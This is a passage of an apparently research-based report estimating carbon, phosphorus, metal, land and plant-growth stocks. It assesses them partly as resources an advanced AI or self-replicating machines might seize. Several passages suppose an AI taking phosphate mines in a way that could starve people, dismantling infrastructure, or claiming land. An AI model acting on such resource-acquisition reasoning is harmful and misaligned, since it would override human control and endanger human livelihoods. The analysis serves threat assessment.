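Some of the body percentages are questionable. Other tables put nitrogen nearer 2.6%, phosphorus nearer 1.1% and aluminium nearer one part per million, ten times Freitas's value. By these figures, humanity contains about 11 million tonnes of nitrogen, 4.6 million tonnes of phosphorus and 400 tonnes of aluminium. The carbon figure is a little high for a population that includes children, and the previous section's figure of about 75 million tonnes is better.

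Oxygen makes up most of the body's weight because the body is mostly water, and the air contains over a million billion tonnes of free oxygen. The air also holds plenty of nitrogen, around 10¹⁸ kg according to Halloy and colleagues. Freitas lists nitrogen as scarce because his table compares only bodies and crust. Using atmospheric nitrogen takes energy because the two atoms in each molecule are tightly bound. Few organisms can separate them, though fertiliser factories do so routinely.

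Rock contains far more silicon, iron and aluminium per kilogram than living things do. A 50 kg person contains about 13 grams of silicon, while 50 kg of average rock contains nearly 14 kg. The same rock has about 4 kg of aluminium, compared with a few milligrams in the person. In rock, these elements are bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least 31 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium, 32 for silicon and 7 for iron. Even if extracting them from living things took less energy, living things contain too little of them to replace rock as a source.

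### Living matter as an ore of carbon

Carbon is the exception, and Freitas based his argument on it. The nanorobots he had in mind would be made largely of diamond-like material. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight and average crustal rock 0.032%, so living matter is around 700 times richer. It also contains chemical energy, so a robot could use it as both building material and fuel. Freitas therefore calls biomass "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy" and thinks rock is a much less likely target because ordinary rock contains so little usable energy.

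This comparison of averages is sound, but miners don't dig average rock. Limestone is 12% carbon, about half as rich as living matter, and coal is about three times as rich. A better test is to list the main stores of carbon and compare how much material an agent would have to process to get carbon from each. The recent figures in the table below are round values that carbon-cycle researchers commonly use.

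| Store | Freitas's figure (Gt of carbon) | Recent figure (Gt of carbon) | Material per kg of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 1,100 | 500–550 | 4.4 kg |
| Air | 520 | 900 | 5,600 kg |
| Soil and permafrost | Not listed | 3,000 | About 100 kg |
| Carbon dissolved in the ocean | 38,000 | 37,500 | 36,000 kg |
| Methane trapped in ice under the sea floor | 10,000–20,000 | About 2,000 | 10 kg if pure |
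| Coal, oil and gas | 10,000–20,000 | 900 in proven reserves, over 10,000 in all | 1.2–1.7 kg |
| Carbonate rock | 10 million | 60 million | 8 kg as limestone |

Freitas's figure for living things is twice that of the 2018 census. He writes that bacteria may account for nearly half of all biomass, a common view after Whitman's 1998 estimate of the mass of deep microbes, and this probably explains most of the difference. With the census's smaller total, his robots would run out of biomass at about half the total mass he calculated, but each kilogram they consumed would contain as much carbon as before.

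His figure for air, 520 Gt, is low for a different reason. It comes from treating carbon dioxide's share of the atmosphere's molecules, then 362 parts per million, as its share of the atmosphere's weight. A carbon dioxide molecule is about one and a half times as heavy as an average molecule of air, so the correct total was nearly 800 Gt. The total has since grown to about 900 Gt as people have burned more fossil fuel.

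The figure for carbonate rock is based on an assumed 320 parts per million of carbon throughout the crust. Estimates based on the volume of sedimentary rock are several times higher. By either method, carbonate rock contains at least ten thousand times as much carbon as all living things.

Living matter is rich in carbon but holds a small total amount. Seawater holds some 70 times as much carbon, but at an extremely low concentration. Limestone is fairly rich in carbon and holds an enormous amount, but its carbon is fully bound to oxygen. Freeing each kilogram of that carbon takes about 15 megajoules to drive carbon dioxide out of the rock and another 33 to split the carbon dioxide. The carbon in wood or flesh still holds much of the energy that plants put into it.

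Which of these matters more depends on the agent's technology and ambitions. For a small, simple machine with no power supply, living matter may be the best material. It is on the surface over most of the land, and the machine could use it as fuel as well as material. An agent with solar farms or reactors doesn't need to get energy from its raw material, which removes Freitas's main reason for dismissing rock. If it wanted more than about 500 Gt of carbon, it would need equipment for processing limestone, coal or seawater anyway. With that equipment, living things would add very little to its supply.

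Better technology would also make grade less important. The least work that physics allows for separating a substance from a mixture depends only on the logarithm of its dilution:

minimum work per mole = R × T × ln(1/x)

R is the gas constant (8.31 joules per mole per degree), T is the temperature in kelvin and x is the fraction of molecules that are wanted. For carbon dioxide in today's air, x is about 0.00043, and at room temperature the minimum is 19 kilojoules per mole, or 1.6 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. That is one-twentieth of the 33 megajoules needed to remove the oxygen afterwards. Present machines for capturing carbon dioxide use more than ten times the minimum, partly because they have to move so much air. An agent that came close to the minimum could use the atmosphere as a good source of carbon.

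Freitas himself considered several such alternatives, including robots that grow on the sea floor from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, and robots that float in the air and build themselves from its gases using sunlight. He also thought the greatest near-term danger might come from simple robots that consumed tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, because these materials are uniform. A forest contains thousands of different compounds, and a machine that could digest all of them would be much harder to design. Living matter therefore rates poorly on uniformity, a part of ore quality that carbon percentages don't measure.

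### When carbon is not the bottleneck

Even a diamond-like machine needs other elements. Freitas took the composition of three published designs and divided the share of each element they required by its share in bodies or in crust, whichever was larger. The answer is roughly how much longer a robot would take to copy itself while it waited for that element. The designs use up to 7.98% sulphur, and the body contains 0.197%:

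7.98 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 41

A robot feeding on living matter would therefore run short of sulphur long before carbon, and could take 41 times as long to copy itself. By the same method, a shortage of nitrogen could make copying take 19 times as long, and a shortage of phosphorus 13 times as long. Freitas expected that engineers could design around most of these shortages.

Two of Freitas's three examples, a gas pump and a gear, fit poorly with the idea of biomass as ore because they are more than half silicon and only 20–25% carbon. Silicon makes up over a quarter of the crust and almost none of a body. The third example, a device for fine positioning, is 58% carbon and 4% silicon. Freitas also mentions building with sapphire, which is aluminium oxide, or titanium carbide, and he accepts that machines made of such materials would be less of a direct threat to living things. Today's factories, solar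 panels and computer chips also rely mostly on silicon and metals. How attractive living matter is as a raw material therefore depends heavily on which materials the machines are designed to use, which nobody has yet had to decide.

### Carbon and phosphorus in human bodies

To work out humanity's share of accessible carbon, one must first decide what counts as accessible. A reasonable list is living things, air, soil and permafrost, the ocean, and proven reserves of fossil fuel:

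0.075 ÷ (500 + 900 + 3,000 + 37,500 + 900) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶

Human bodies hold about two parts in a million of Earth's carbon when the total includes the ocean but not carbonate rock. Leaving out the ocean, on the ground that its carbon is too dilute, raises the share to 14 parts in a million. Including carbonate rock lowers it to about one part in a billion. These choices affect the share much more than the uncertainty about how much carbon a body contains.

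Phosphorus is the element most likely to be in short supply. It has no significant gaseous form, so it moves only in rock, water, soil and living things. Halloy and colleagues describe it as a long-term limit on how much life can grow. Proven reserves of phosphate rock are about 74 billion tonnes and contain nearly 10 billion tonnes of phosphorus. Human bodies contain 2.9 to 4.6 million tonnes, which is 0.03–0.05% of the phosphorus in those reserves, or about five to eight weeks of present mining. Adding the roughly 140 billion tonnes of phosphorus in soil and seawater reduces the human share to 20–30 parts per million.

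That is more than ten times humanity's share of carbon, but human bodies are still a poor source of phosphorus. Phosphate rock is at least ten times as rich in it and comes in large, uniform beds. Human survival depends on the phosphorus in farm soil and fertiliser, so an agent that wanted phosphorus badly could starve people by taking over the mines. It would get thousands of times as much phosphorus from the mines as their bodies contain.

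### The mass of human-made things

People have turned a great deal of rock into other things. Elhacham and colleagues define human-made mass as the solid objects people have made and still use, such as buildings, roads and machines, but not demolished structures, landfill or the soil that miners move aside. They estimate that this mass was 35 Gt in 1900, 3% of the dry mass of living things. It then doubled about every 20 years, reaching roughly 1,100 Gt in 2020. It overtook the dry mass of all life that year, give or take six years.

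Most of the uncertainty in that date comes from the estimate of living matter. The error in dry biomass is about 16%, or 176 Gt, which equals about six years of growth in human-made mass at 30 Gt a year. The date also depends on what is counted. Including waste moves the crossing earlier, to 2013, and including the water in living things moves it later, to about 2037.

Some later estimates are slightly higher. Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues (2024), in *From extraction to end-uses and waste management*, tracked materials through the economies of 177 countries from extraction to disposal, and found 1,093 Gt in use by 2016. If growth has continued at 30 Gt a year, the total today is about 1,400 Gt. Their breakdown shows how little of it is machinery:

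| Use in 2016 | Mass (Gt) |
|---|---|
| Roads | 313 |
| Residential buildings | 290 |
| Other civil engineering | 243 |
| Non-residential buildings | 234 |
| Machinery, vehicles and short-lived products | 13 |

Other researchers have estimated parts of this total using different methods. Haberl, Baumgart and colleagues (2025), in *Weighing the global built environment*, mapped the volume of the world's buildings from satellite data and multiplied it by typical amounts of material per cubic metre. They got 547 Gt (range 391 to 672), close to the 524 Gt in the two building rows above. For transport, *Material and carbon implications of future mobility infrastructure expansion around the world* estimates 355 Gt in 2024, nearly three-quarters of it sand, gravel and similar aggregates.

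Estimates of the totals agree, but estimates of the parts differ widely. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 studies, found that the highest worldwide estimate for a given use was typically about twice the lowest. The highest estimate was seven times the lowest for non-residential buildings, and 100 times the lowest for the copper in those buildings. The 6% uncertainty that Elhacham and colleagues assign to human-made mass therefore looks optimistic. Since the total doubles about every 20 years, an error of a factor of two would move the crossing date by about two decades. "Around 2020" is a good central estimate, but the exact year is uncertain.

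The origin of this mass matters more than the date for judging what an agent might take. Elhacham and colleagues stress that it comes mainly from rocks and minerals, which are vastly more abundant than living matter. Industry adds about 74 kg of human-made objects per person each week, more than an average body weighs, and gets nearly all of that material from quarries and mines. An AI that inherited and expanded this industry would start by digging up the same rock.

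### Refined metal and carbon in products

Objects in use also contain refined material that people have already used energy to extract. Steel is probably the most useful of these materials to an industrial agent. worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2025* (2025) lists annual production from 2016 to 2024 that adds up to 16.6 Gt. Some of this became scrap in factories before reaching a finished product. *Material efficiency at the component level* puts the steel that entered final use in 2023 at 1.31 Gt, compared with production of 1.90 Gt that year. Applying the same ratio to all nine years gives about 11 Gt of steel in finished products. Most of it is still in use, along with a lot of older steel.

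All human bodies together contain about 25,000 tonnes of iron. The steel from those nine years alone weighs more than 400,000 times as much. At the 2023 rate, the world puts as much steel into use every ten minutes as there is iron in all human bodies. In the same year, 71 million tonnes of aluminium entered use. At that rate, it takes between 20 seconds and three minutes to match the aluminium in all human bodies, depending on which estimate of the body's aluminium content is right.

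Single categories of equipment can also outweigh all humans. The world's cars weigh about 2 Gt, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, which is five times as much as all the people. *Recycling fossil infrastructure for cleaner energy transitions* estimates that oil and gas equipment, pipelines, coal mines and fossil-fuelled power plants contain 1.34 Gt of steel (range 0.84 to 2.26 Gt). Even the lowest figure in that range is over 30,000 times the mass of iron in human bodies.

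Products are also a better source of carbon than people. Manufacturers have made about 11 Gt of plastic to date, according to *The potential of CO2-based production cycles in biotechnology*, and the most common kinds are about 85% carbon. A year's production contains around 0.3 Gt of carbon, four times as much as all human bodies. Plastic is also dry and comes in relatively few chemical types, so a machine could process it far more easily than flesh.

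Recovering material from products is also difficult. A single steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements, many in trace amounts, and Halloy and colleagues report that the European Union recycles only 24% of its metals. The rate is low partly because of today's prices and sorting methods, and a capable AI could do better. Melting scrap steel takes around 1.4 megajoules per kilogram, a fifth of the minimum energy needed to free iron from its ore, so existing structures could well be worth dismantling early. An AI that did this would not need to touch anyone's body, but people would lose the pipes, power lines, vehicles and buildings they depend on.

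## Measuring how much land people use

People use anywhere from about 1% to over 80% of the world's land, depending on what counts as use. Towns and cities hold much of the world's human-made mass but cover only about 1% of its land. Crops and pasture cover more than a third. Counting every district with at least a few inhabitants gives the highest figure. The area of crops and pasture is the most useful figure for an argument about habitat loss.

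### All land, ice-free land and habitable land

Earth has about 149 million km² of land, of which about 15 million lies under the ice of Antarctica and Greenland. Most land-use datasets exclude the ice and the larger lakes, which leaves 130 to 132 million km². Some authors also exclude deserts, bare rock, salt flats and dunes, and call the remaining land, roughly 105 million km², habitable. This last total is the least standard, because herders make a living on land that other people would call barren.

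The percentage of land used for agriculture depends heavily on which total is used. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts agricultural land in 2023 at 4,800 million hectares (48 million km²). That is 32% of all land, 37% of ice-free land and 46% of habitable land. *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* gives about 50% of habitable land for 2010. Agricultural land has shrunk by only 2% since 2001, so most of the gap between 46% and 50% must come from rounding and from different estimates of agricultural and habitable land.

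### From cities to managed forest

The table below lists land uses roughly in order of how completely they replace what grew there before. The figures for cropland and pasture come from the FAO, and those for built-up land and managed forest come from *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from a study of human modification and partly overlaps the other categories.

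| Kind of use | Area (million km²) | Share of all land | Share of ice-free land | Share of habitable land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up land, 2020 | 1.6 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Cropland, 2023 | 16 | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Permanent pasture, 2023 | 32 | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Managed forest, 2020 | 20 | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| All four together | 70 | 47% | 54% | 66% |
| Any measurable modification, 2022 | 75 | 51% | 57% | 72% |

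The figures in the lower rows of the habitable column are a little too high, because some pasture and some modified land is semi-desert, which the 105 million km² doesn't include.

About a fifth of cropland was lying fallow or growing grass instead of crops in 2021. FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021* divides that year's 15.8 million km² of cropland into 10.9 million of temporary crops such as wheat and rice, 1.8 million of permanent crops such as oil palm and coffee, 1.7 million of fallow land and 1.4 million of temporary meadow.

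Forest is harder to sort into used and unused. FAO's 2025 forest assessment found 41.4 million km² of forest, or 32% of land, according to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows*. Just over half of that, 21.3 million km², is under a formal management plan, as Krishi Jagran's *Deforestation slows globally, India moves up to 9th position* reports from the same assessment. But forest with a plan may not be logged, and people log plenty of forest without one. Matej and colleagues instead count all closed forest outside wilderness as forestry land. Their total of 19.9 million km² is close to the area under management plans, but the two may cover different forests.

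### National reports and satellite images

FAO's totals combine what governments report with estimates for those that report nothing. Countries use a shared classification, and FAO's *Land Use Statistics and Indicators* explains that land in use includes any area under the active management of a country's institutions. A nature reserve with a staff of wardens would therefore count as in use. National reports cover owned, taxed or farmed land well but are weaker on land that people use for a few weeks a year without paperwork.

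Satellites record the light that each patch of ground reflects over the seasons. To turn these records into a map, researchers label sample patches by hand as cropland, forest, water and so on, then train a program to assign every other patch to the class it most resembles. The map shows land cover, which is what is on the ground. This differs from land use, which is what people do there, because a forest that a company will log in ten years can look the same as one that nobody will ever log.

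For cropland, the two methods agree well. Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues (2025), in *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems*, combined four satellite datasets and got 15.60 million km², compared with 15.62 million in the FAO estimate they used. The match is partly luck, since their map showed 12% more cropland in the United States and 12% less in Europe than detailed regional maps did. The world total is probably accurate to within several percent, but the figures for individual countries are less certain.

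Matej and colleagues used both kinds of data, in a fixed order. They divided the land into cells up to about a kilometre across and filled each cell step by step:

1. They took built-up land from a European Space Agency satellite map.
2. They spread each country's reported cropland over its cells, starting with those whose land cover suited crops best.
3. They set aside wilderness, which includes land too cold or dry to grow much.
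4. They spread each country's reported pasture over suitable land in the same way, and took some from the edges of the wilderness if they ran out.
5. They counted the remaining closed forest as forestry land.
6. They classed everything left over, much of it open woodland and scrub, as additional grazing land.

This method makes the areas add up to the total, so no land is missing or counted twice. But any error in the early steps carries through to the last one.

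### Why pasture causes the most disagreement

That last step is the main reason why Matej and colleagues count 47.1 million km² of grazing land and FAO counts 32 million. The extra 15 million km² is nearly as large as all the world's cropland, and whether it counts as used depends on whether occasional grazing is enough. In this dataset, built-up land and cropland cover 11% of Africa's land, and adding grazing land raises the share to 52%.

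Other ways of measuring the same sort of country give other totals:

| What is measured | Area (million km²) | Share of ice-free land |
|---|---|---|
| Grassland, as a type of vegetation | 30 | 23% |
| Permanent meadows and pastures in national reports | 32 | 25% |
| Grazing land, including leftover open land | 47 | 36% |
| Rangelands | About 65 | About half |

The first and last rows need some explanation. MacDougall, Vanzant and colleagues (2026), in *The global extent of the grassland biome*, found that earlier estimates of grassland ranged from 3.5% to 42% of the land, a difference of more than 50 million km². They compared recent satellite maps with sites on six continents that local experts had classified, and estimated that grassland covers 22.8% of the land. They attribute the earlier range to inconsistent definitions and misclassification, especially where trees and shrubs grow among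 the grass. Their total is close to FAO's figure for pasture, but this is largely coincidence, because some grassland has no livestock and many animals graze in shrubland or under trees. The rangeland figure is from FAO's *International Year of Rangelands and Pastoralists*. FAO therefore publishes both 25% for pasture and about 50% for rangeland, two categories that readers could easily confuse.

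Better satellites will only partly settle how much land people use. Sharper images help with misclassification, such as confusion between sown grass and crops. *Annual 30-m maps of global grassland class and extent (2000–2022)* compared its map with another and found that 16% of its cultivated grassland was classed as cropland on the other map. But images can't show how many livestock an area must have before it counts as used. Cropland doesn't have this problem, because a field is either ploughed or not.

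### Scoring degrees of modification

Researchers can also score each piece of land from 0 (wild) to 1 (completely transformed), rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. Theobald and colleagues did this for 16 kinds of human pressure, including housing, crops, grazing, mines, roads, logging and reservoirs. For each pressure, they multiplied the fraction of a 300-metre square it occupies by an intensity, based on how much non-renewable energy is needed to maintain the activity. The intensity is 0.85 for housing, 0.39 for a field with one crop a year, 0.67 for a field with three, 0.30 for pasture and 0.06 for a planted forest.

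Several pressures on the same square combine as

H = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂)(1 − H₃)…

which keeps the total below 1. A square that consists entirely of single-crop field scores 0.39. If people from a nearby town add 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.61 × 0.95, or 0.42.

Pasture gets a lower score where there are fewer animals. Its footprint is √(livestock units per square kilometre ÷ 1,000). If each animal counts as one unit, ten cattle on a square kilometre give a footprint of √0.01 = 0.1 and a score of 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03.

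In 2022 the average score for the world's land was 0.11. By class, the results were:

| Modification | Score | Share of land |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 0.01 | 43% |
| Low | 0.01–0.1 | 27% |
| Moderate | 0.1–0.4 | 20% |
| High or very high | Over 0.4 | 10% |

People have measurably modified 57% of the land, at least moderately modified 30% and highly modified 10%. The last figure needs careful reading because ordinary farmland scores very close to 0.4, the cutoff between moderate and high modification. The single-crop field above, for example, is only moderately modified until the town's visitors raise its score above 0.4.

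To test the map, the team compared it with people's readings of aerial and satellite photographs at 10,000 spots. The typical error was 0.18, which is larger than the world average score. The map is therefore unreliable for any one square, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over large areas. It also leaves out shifting cultivation, hunting and gathering by design, so the 43% with very low modification includes land where people have long lived.

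Some other indexes give higher figures than Theobald and colleagues' index. Venter, Sanderson and colleagues (2016), in *Sixteen years of change in the global terrestrial human footprint*, mapped eight kinds of pressure, and two of them wrote in Scientific American's *Signs of hope for nature in a rapidly degrading world* that three-quarters of the planet is significantly affected. Theobald and colleagues attribute much of the difference to roads. The footprint index extends a road's influence up to about 14 km to either side, fading with distance, while theirs counts only the roadway and separately estimates how many people can reach the land around it. One kilometre of a 40-metre-wide highway occupies 0.04 km², but a strip reaching 14 km either way covers 28 km², or 700 times as much. Hunters and settlers spread out from roads, so some allowance for the surrounding land is reasonable, but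 using the same allowance for every road will exaggerate the effect of a little-used desert track.

### Land that people have left alone

The land outside all these categories can be measured too, and here again the answer depends on how strict the test is. In the dataset by Matej and colleagues, wilderness is what remains after built-up land, cropland, grazing land and forestry:

131.6 − 1.6 − 15.7 − 47.1 − 19.9 = 47.3 million km²

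Wilderness makes up 36% of the total. It was identified from maps of unbroken forest and of the human footprint, and land was added where plants could grow less than 20 grams of carbon per square metre in a year, about 4% of the average for all land. Around 13 million km² of the wilderness is in Africa and 10 million km² is in Russia and Central Asia. Europe outside Russia has almost none. Much of this land is empty because it is hard to live on, which makes it a poor substitute for farmland.

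In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) applied a stricter test and found that only 19% of land was wild in 2017. They divided the land into hexagons of about 96 km² and classified each one at 60 dates, using a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use called HYDE 3.2. A hexagon is "wild" only if it has no inhabitants and no crops, pasture or towns. It is "intensive" if those uses cover at least 20% of it, and "cultured" if it falls in between. In 2017, 51% of the land was in intensive hexagons and 30% in cultured ones. The 51% includes land that people don't farm or build on, since 20 km² of pasture is enough to make a whole hexagon intensive.

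Ellis and colleagues found that people already lived on 72.5% of the land by 10,000 BCE, so the wild share has fallen only from 27.5% to 19% in 12,000 years. They conclude that most of what people now call untouched nature has a long history of burning, hunting, planting and herding. They attribute today's loss of species mainly to heavier use of land that earlier societies had used lightly, and only rarely to the conversion of untouched land.

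The usual reply is that people can use land for a long time without using it intensively. In 10,000 BCE, perhaps five million people were spread over 72.5% of the land, an average of about five per 96 km² hexagon. A forest with so few hunter-gatherers may differ very little from one with none. A classification with no category between land without people and "cultured" land can't distinguish light use from use that changed the land permanently.

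The evidence for the early date is also thin. An older version of the reconstruction had 82% of the land still wild in 6000 BCE, and the figure fell so far mainly because the new version spreads small populations over much more territory. The new version has people in roughly half of Amazonia 12,000 years ago, but archaeologists have dated only a few dozen sites there to more than 8,000 years ago. This doesn't prove that few people lived there, because most excavation has been near large rivers. Ellis and colleagues believe the reconstruction underestimates early settlement, and they point to North America, where it leaves nearly half the land empty. They make a stronger case that people were widespread than they do for any particular percentage. Neither claim shows that the land was heavily used, and the land use they classify as intensive occurs mostly in recent centuries.

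Change within living memory is better documented. Winkler, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Global land use changes are four times greater than previously estimated*, combined satellite data with national statistics and found that 32% of the world's land changed use or cover between 1960 and 2019. A map of a single year doesn't show which forests were once fields.

### Three answers for the tundra

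The definitions can differ widely for a single biome (a large region with one type of climate and vegetation), as they do for the treeless land of the far north.

| Definition of used land | Share of tundra |
|---|---|
| Cropland | Close to 0% |
| At least moderate modification | Under 5% |
| Any inhabitants or intensive use | 43.5% |

The first two figures come from the modification scores. The first is the contribution of crops to the tundra's average score, which rounds to zero. The second is an upper limit based on the tundra's average score for all pressures together, 0.0046. If a share s of the tundra scored 0.1 or more, the average would be at least 0.1 × s, so s can't be larger than 0.046, or 4.6%. The third comes from Ellis and colleagues, who classify 56.5% of the tundra as wild. The two teams use different maps of where tundra begins, but that can't explain a gap this wide. Nearly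 all of the gap comes from land where a few people live but leave hardly any mark that Theobald and colleagues would count.

The first share is useful for finding how much tundra produces crops, and the third for finding how much of it an AI could build on without displacing anybody.

### The land that feeds people

In 10,000 BCE, about five million people lived by hunting and gathering on some 94 million km². Today 48 million km² of farmland and, to a lesser extent, fisheries feed nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people. The farmland consists of 16 million km² of cropland (about 1,900 m² per person) and 32 million km² of pasture (about 3,900 m² per person).

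Cropland produces most of people's food. In 2023, crops grew on about 12.8 million km² of it. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) gives a harvested area of 15 million km² for the main crops in 2024, which is larger because a field that yields two harvests a year counts twice. Some of the harvest is cotton, rubber or fuel, and much of it is animal feed.

People could live on less than 48 million km² if they farmed more intensively or ate fewer animal products. Since 2001, cropland has grown by about 0.8 million km² and pasture has shrunk by 1.5 million, while the value of farm output per hectare has risen by more than 60%. Counting all the open land that livestock may graze would raise the area to about 63 million km², but the additional land is mostly poor and supports few animals. The best single figure to compare with the area an AI might want for factories or solar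 panels is 48 million km², or about 9% of Earth's surface, including the sea.

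## Measuring how much plant growth people take

Area is a crude guide to what land provides. Paudel, Ovando-Montejo and Lant (2021), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, report that a square metre of French Guiana grows over a hundred times as much plant matter in a year as a square metre of Western Sahara. Ecologists therefore also compare what people take from the land with what it could grow, a measure called the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). Recent estimates of HANPP range from 11.7 to 14.9 Gt of carbon a year, a fifth to a quarter of what the world's land would grow if nobody used it. This is equivalent to 14 to 17 terawatts.

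### Potential, actual and remaining growth

Land plants take 110–120 Gt of carbon from the air each year by photosynthesis and use about half of it to stay alive. The other half becomes leaves, wood, roots and seeds. This growth, called net primary production (NPP), feeds nearly every animal, fungus and microbe on land.

Calculating HANPP requires three versions of NPP. Potential NPP is what natural vegetation would grow in today's climate if people did not use the land. Actual NPP is what the present vegetation grows. Remaining NPP is what the harvest leaves behind for other species. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, define HANPP as

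HANPP = potential NPP − remaining NPP

which is the same as

HANPP = harvest + (potential NPP − actual NPP)

Harvest here means all the plant material people remove or kill. It includes grain, timber and the grass livestock eat, as well as straw left on the field and the roots of felled trees. Many versions add vegetation that burns in fires people start. The part in brackets is the growth lost because people changed the land, for example by replacing forest with a field or a car park.

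Some of these quantities are harder to estimate than others. Governments publish crop and timber harvests, and researchers multiply them by standard factors to include straw, branches and roots. Nobody measures how much grass livestock eat, so Matej and colleagues estimate how much feed each country's animals need, subtract feed crops and straw, and assume the animals graze the rest. Potential NPP comes entirely from a computer model, because most of the vegetation it describes no longer exists.

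### A hectare of cleared forest

Suppose that a hectare of forest grows 5.7 tonnes of carbon a year and a farmer clears it for crops. That is the average potential NPP of the land now under crops in both Africa and Asia, according to the dataset by Matej and colleagues. Dividing their regional totals for 2020 by area shows how much the result depends on the type of farming:

| Tonnes of carbon per hectare per year | Farmed like average African cropland | Farmed like average Asian cropland |
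|---|---|---|
| Potential NPP | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Actual NPP | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Harvest, including what it destroys | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Remaining NPP | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Growth lost through land change | 1.6 | −2.5 |
| HANPP | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| HANPP as a share of potential NPP | 72% | 63% |

On the African hectare, HANPP is 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1 tonnes. The crops grow less than the forest did, as crops have in most of the world compared with the vegetation they replaced. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) explain in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* that crops have a shorter growing season than wild vegetation and that one or two species can't use all the sunlight that a mixture of native plants would.

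On the Asian hectare, irrigation, fertiliser and repeated cropping raise growth well above its natural level, so the lost growth is negative and HANPP is 6.1 − 2.5 = 3.6 tonnes. The farmer harvests more carbon than the forest would have grown, but still leaves more behind than the African farmer does.

Desert farms can have a negative HANPP. If irrigation raises growth from 0.5 to 8 tonnes per hectare and the farmer harvests 6, the remaining 2 tonnes are still 1.5 tonnes more than the desert would have grown.

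Harvest figures can include plant matter that people don't carry away. Paudel and colleagues put the harvest from maize in Lyon County, Iowa, at 8.55 tonnes of carbon per hectare, based on a yield of 10 tonnes of grain. Plant matter is about 45% carbon, so the grain contains at most 4.5 tonnes of carbon, and the rest is in the stalks, leaves and roots. Much of this material stays in the field and feeds soil life. Haberl and colleagues count it as taken when measuring how far people control an ecosystem, but accept that a study of the land's carbon balance might leave it out.

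The formula also leaves out the wood that built up in the forest before the farmer arrived. Clearing can remove nearly all the standing carbon from a hectare while changing its yearly growth only slightly, so HANPP is a poor guide to how much living matter people have destroyed.

### Cropland takes half

Matej and colleagues' results for the whole world in 2020, in gigatonnes of carbon a year, were as follows:

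| Land | Potential NPP | Harvest | Growth lost through land change | HANPP | Share of potential NPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 8.7 | 6.8 | −0.9 | 5.9 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 23.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 15% |
| Forestry | 14.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 83% |
| Wilderness | 15.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All land | 62.3 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 19% |

Cropland covers 12% of the ice-free land but accounts for half of HANPP. Grazing land covers three times as much land, yet livestock and wood gatherers remove only about 8% of what it could grow. Wilderness covers 36% of the land but accounts for only 24% of potential plant growth, because much of it is cold or dry.

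Some of these entries are assumptions. The team entered zero for forestry because they assumed that managed forests grow as fast as wild ones. For built-up land, they assumed that paving and building remove two-thirds of potential growth and that people cut another sixth in parks and gardens. Their published table lists the share for built-up land as 20%, but the table's totals give 83%, which is consistent with those assumptions.

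HANPP is 36% of potential growth in Europe and 30% in Asia, compared with 13–14% in the Americas and in Russia and Central Asia. Countries vary even more than regions. Around 2000, HANPP was 76% of plant growth in Egypt, where most plants grow in irrigated fields, and under 1% in Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana.

### Why estimates range from 3% to 55%

Published figures for the share of land growth that people take differ more than tenfold. Haberl and colleagues' 2014 review lists them with their definitions:

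| Study | What counts as taken | Gt of carbon a year | Share of potential NPP | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittaker and Likens | Food, feed, timber and other plant matter in direct use | 1.6 | 3% | 1950s |
| Vitousek, low | The same | 2.6 | 3% | 1970s |
| Vitousek, middle | Adds all growth on cropland and plantations, logging waste, land clearing and fires | 20.3 | 27% | 1970s |
| Vitousek, high | Adds growth lost through land change | 29.5 | 39% | 1970s |
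| Wright | Potential minus remaining NPP, without wood harvest or fires | 17.7 | 24% (20–30%) | 1970s–80s |
| Rojstaczer | Vitousek's middle definition | 19.5 | 32% (10–55%) | 1980s–90s |
| Imhoff | Plant growth needed for what people consume | 11.5 | 20% (14–26%) | 1995 |
| Haberl | Potential minus remaining NPP, with wood harvest and fires | 15.6 | 24% | 2000 |
| Krausmann | The same | 14.8 | 25% | 2005 |

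In a 1986 article, the ecologist Peter Vitousek and his colleagues gave three estimates of how much plant growth people take. The low one includes only what people and their livestock use. The middle one counts everything that grows in a wheat field, even the weeds and roots. The high one adds growth that people have prevented, for example by turning land into desert. The claim that "humans take 40% of the planet's growth" is a loose version of the high estimate, which covers only land and includes growth that never happened.

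Secondary sources also quote the 1986 figures differently. Paudel and colleagues give 18.5 Gt and 31% for the middle estimate. Their tonnage is about a tenth lower than the review's, as one would expect if they assumed that dry plant matter is 45% carbon instead of 50%. Their percentage is higher because they divide by actual growth instead of potential growth.

In 2001, a team led by Stuart Rojstaczer used Vitousek's middle definition and estimated the uncertainty of each number in the calculation. Their total was 19.5 Gt, give or take 14. Haberl and colleagues object that the team used worldwide averages when detailed maps were already available. Haberl's group had mapped HANPP in Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, and had also recalculated Vitousek's three estimates with the new data. The results were close to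 the originals, so the group concluded that differences in definition cause most of the spread in estimates.

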